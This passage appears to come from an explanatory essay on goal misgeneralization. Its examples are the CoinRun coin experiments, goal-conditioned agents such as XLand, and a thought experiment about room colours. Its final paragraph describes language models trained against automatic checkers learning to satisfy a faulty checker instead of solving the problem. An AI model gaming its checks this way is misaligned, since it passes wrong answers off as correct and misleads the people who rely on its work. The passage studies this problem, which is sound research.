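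Varied goals help if they separate the two aims. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in a small percentage of training levels made the failure much less common. But if the coin is away from the end in only 2% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 2% of the available reward. Training may therefore take a long time to correct this behavior, particularly if the wrong aim is easier to learn.

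An agent that receives its goal as an input doesn't have to guess which goal to pursue. If it ignores that input, it will do badly when different goals require different actions. In experiments by Nauman and colleagues, performance fell when the network didn't receive a code for the reward in use. The XLand agent responded correctly when its goal changed in the middle of an episode, although this had never happened in training. Both results suggest that training on varied goals teaches an agent to act on the goal it receives.

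The agent can still misinterpret the input. Suppose room A is the only room with red walls, and the agent learns that "go to A" means "find the red walls". It will do well from every starting point and in combination with any other goal. If someone then paints room B red and room A white, the agent will go to B when told to go to A. Thousands of extra goals wouldn't reveal the mistake as long as the walls stayed the same colour, but a few episodes with repainted walls could.

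Language models trained on problems with automatic checkers have a similar ambiguity. A model that tries to solve the problem and a model that tries to satisfy the checker get the same reward whenever the checker is right. High scores on new types of problem, such as those Zeng and colleagues report, are evidence of skill but don't show which aim the model has learned. Zeng and colleagues found it hard to get language models to write checkers that work reliably for every kind of answer, so larger, automatically generated collections of problems may contain more mistakes. If a faulty checker rewards a wrong answer, training favours the model that tries to satisfy the checker until someone finds the mistake and corrects the reward.
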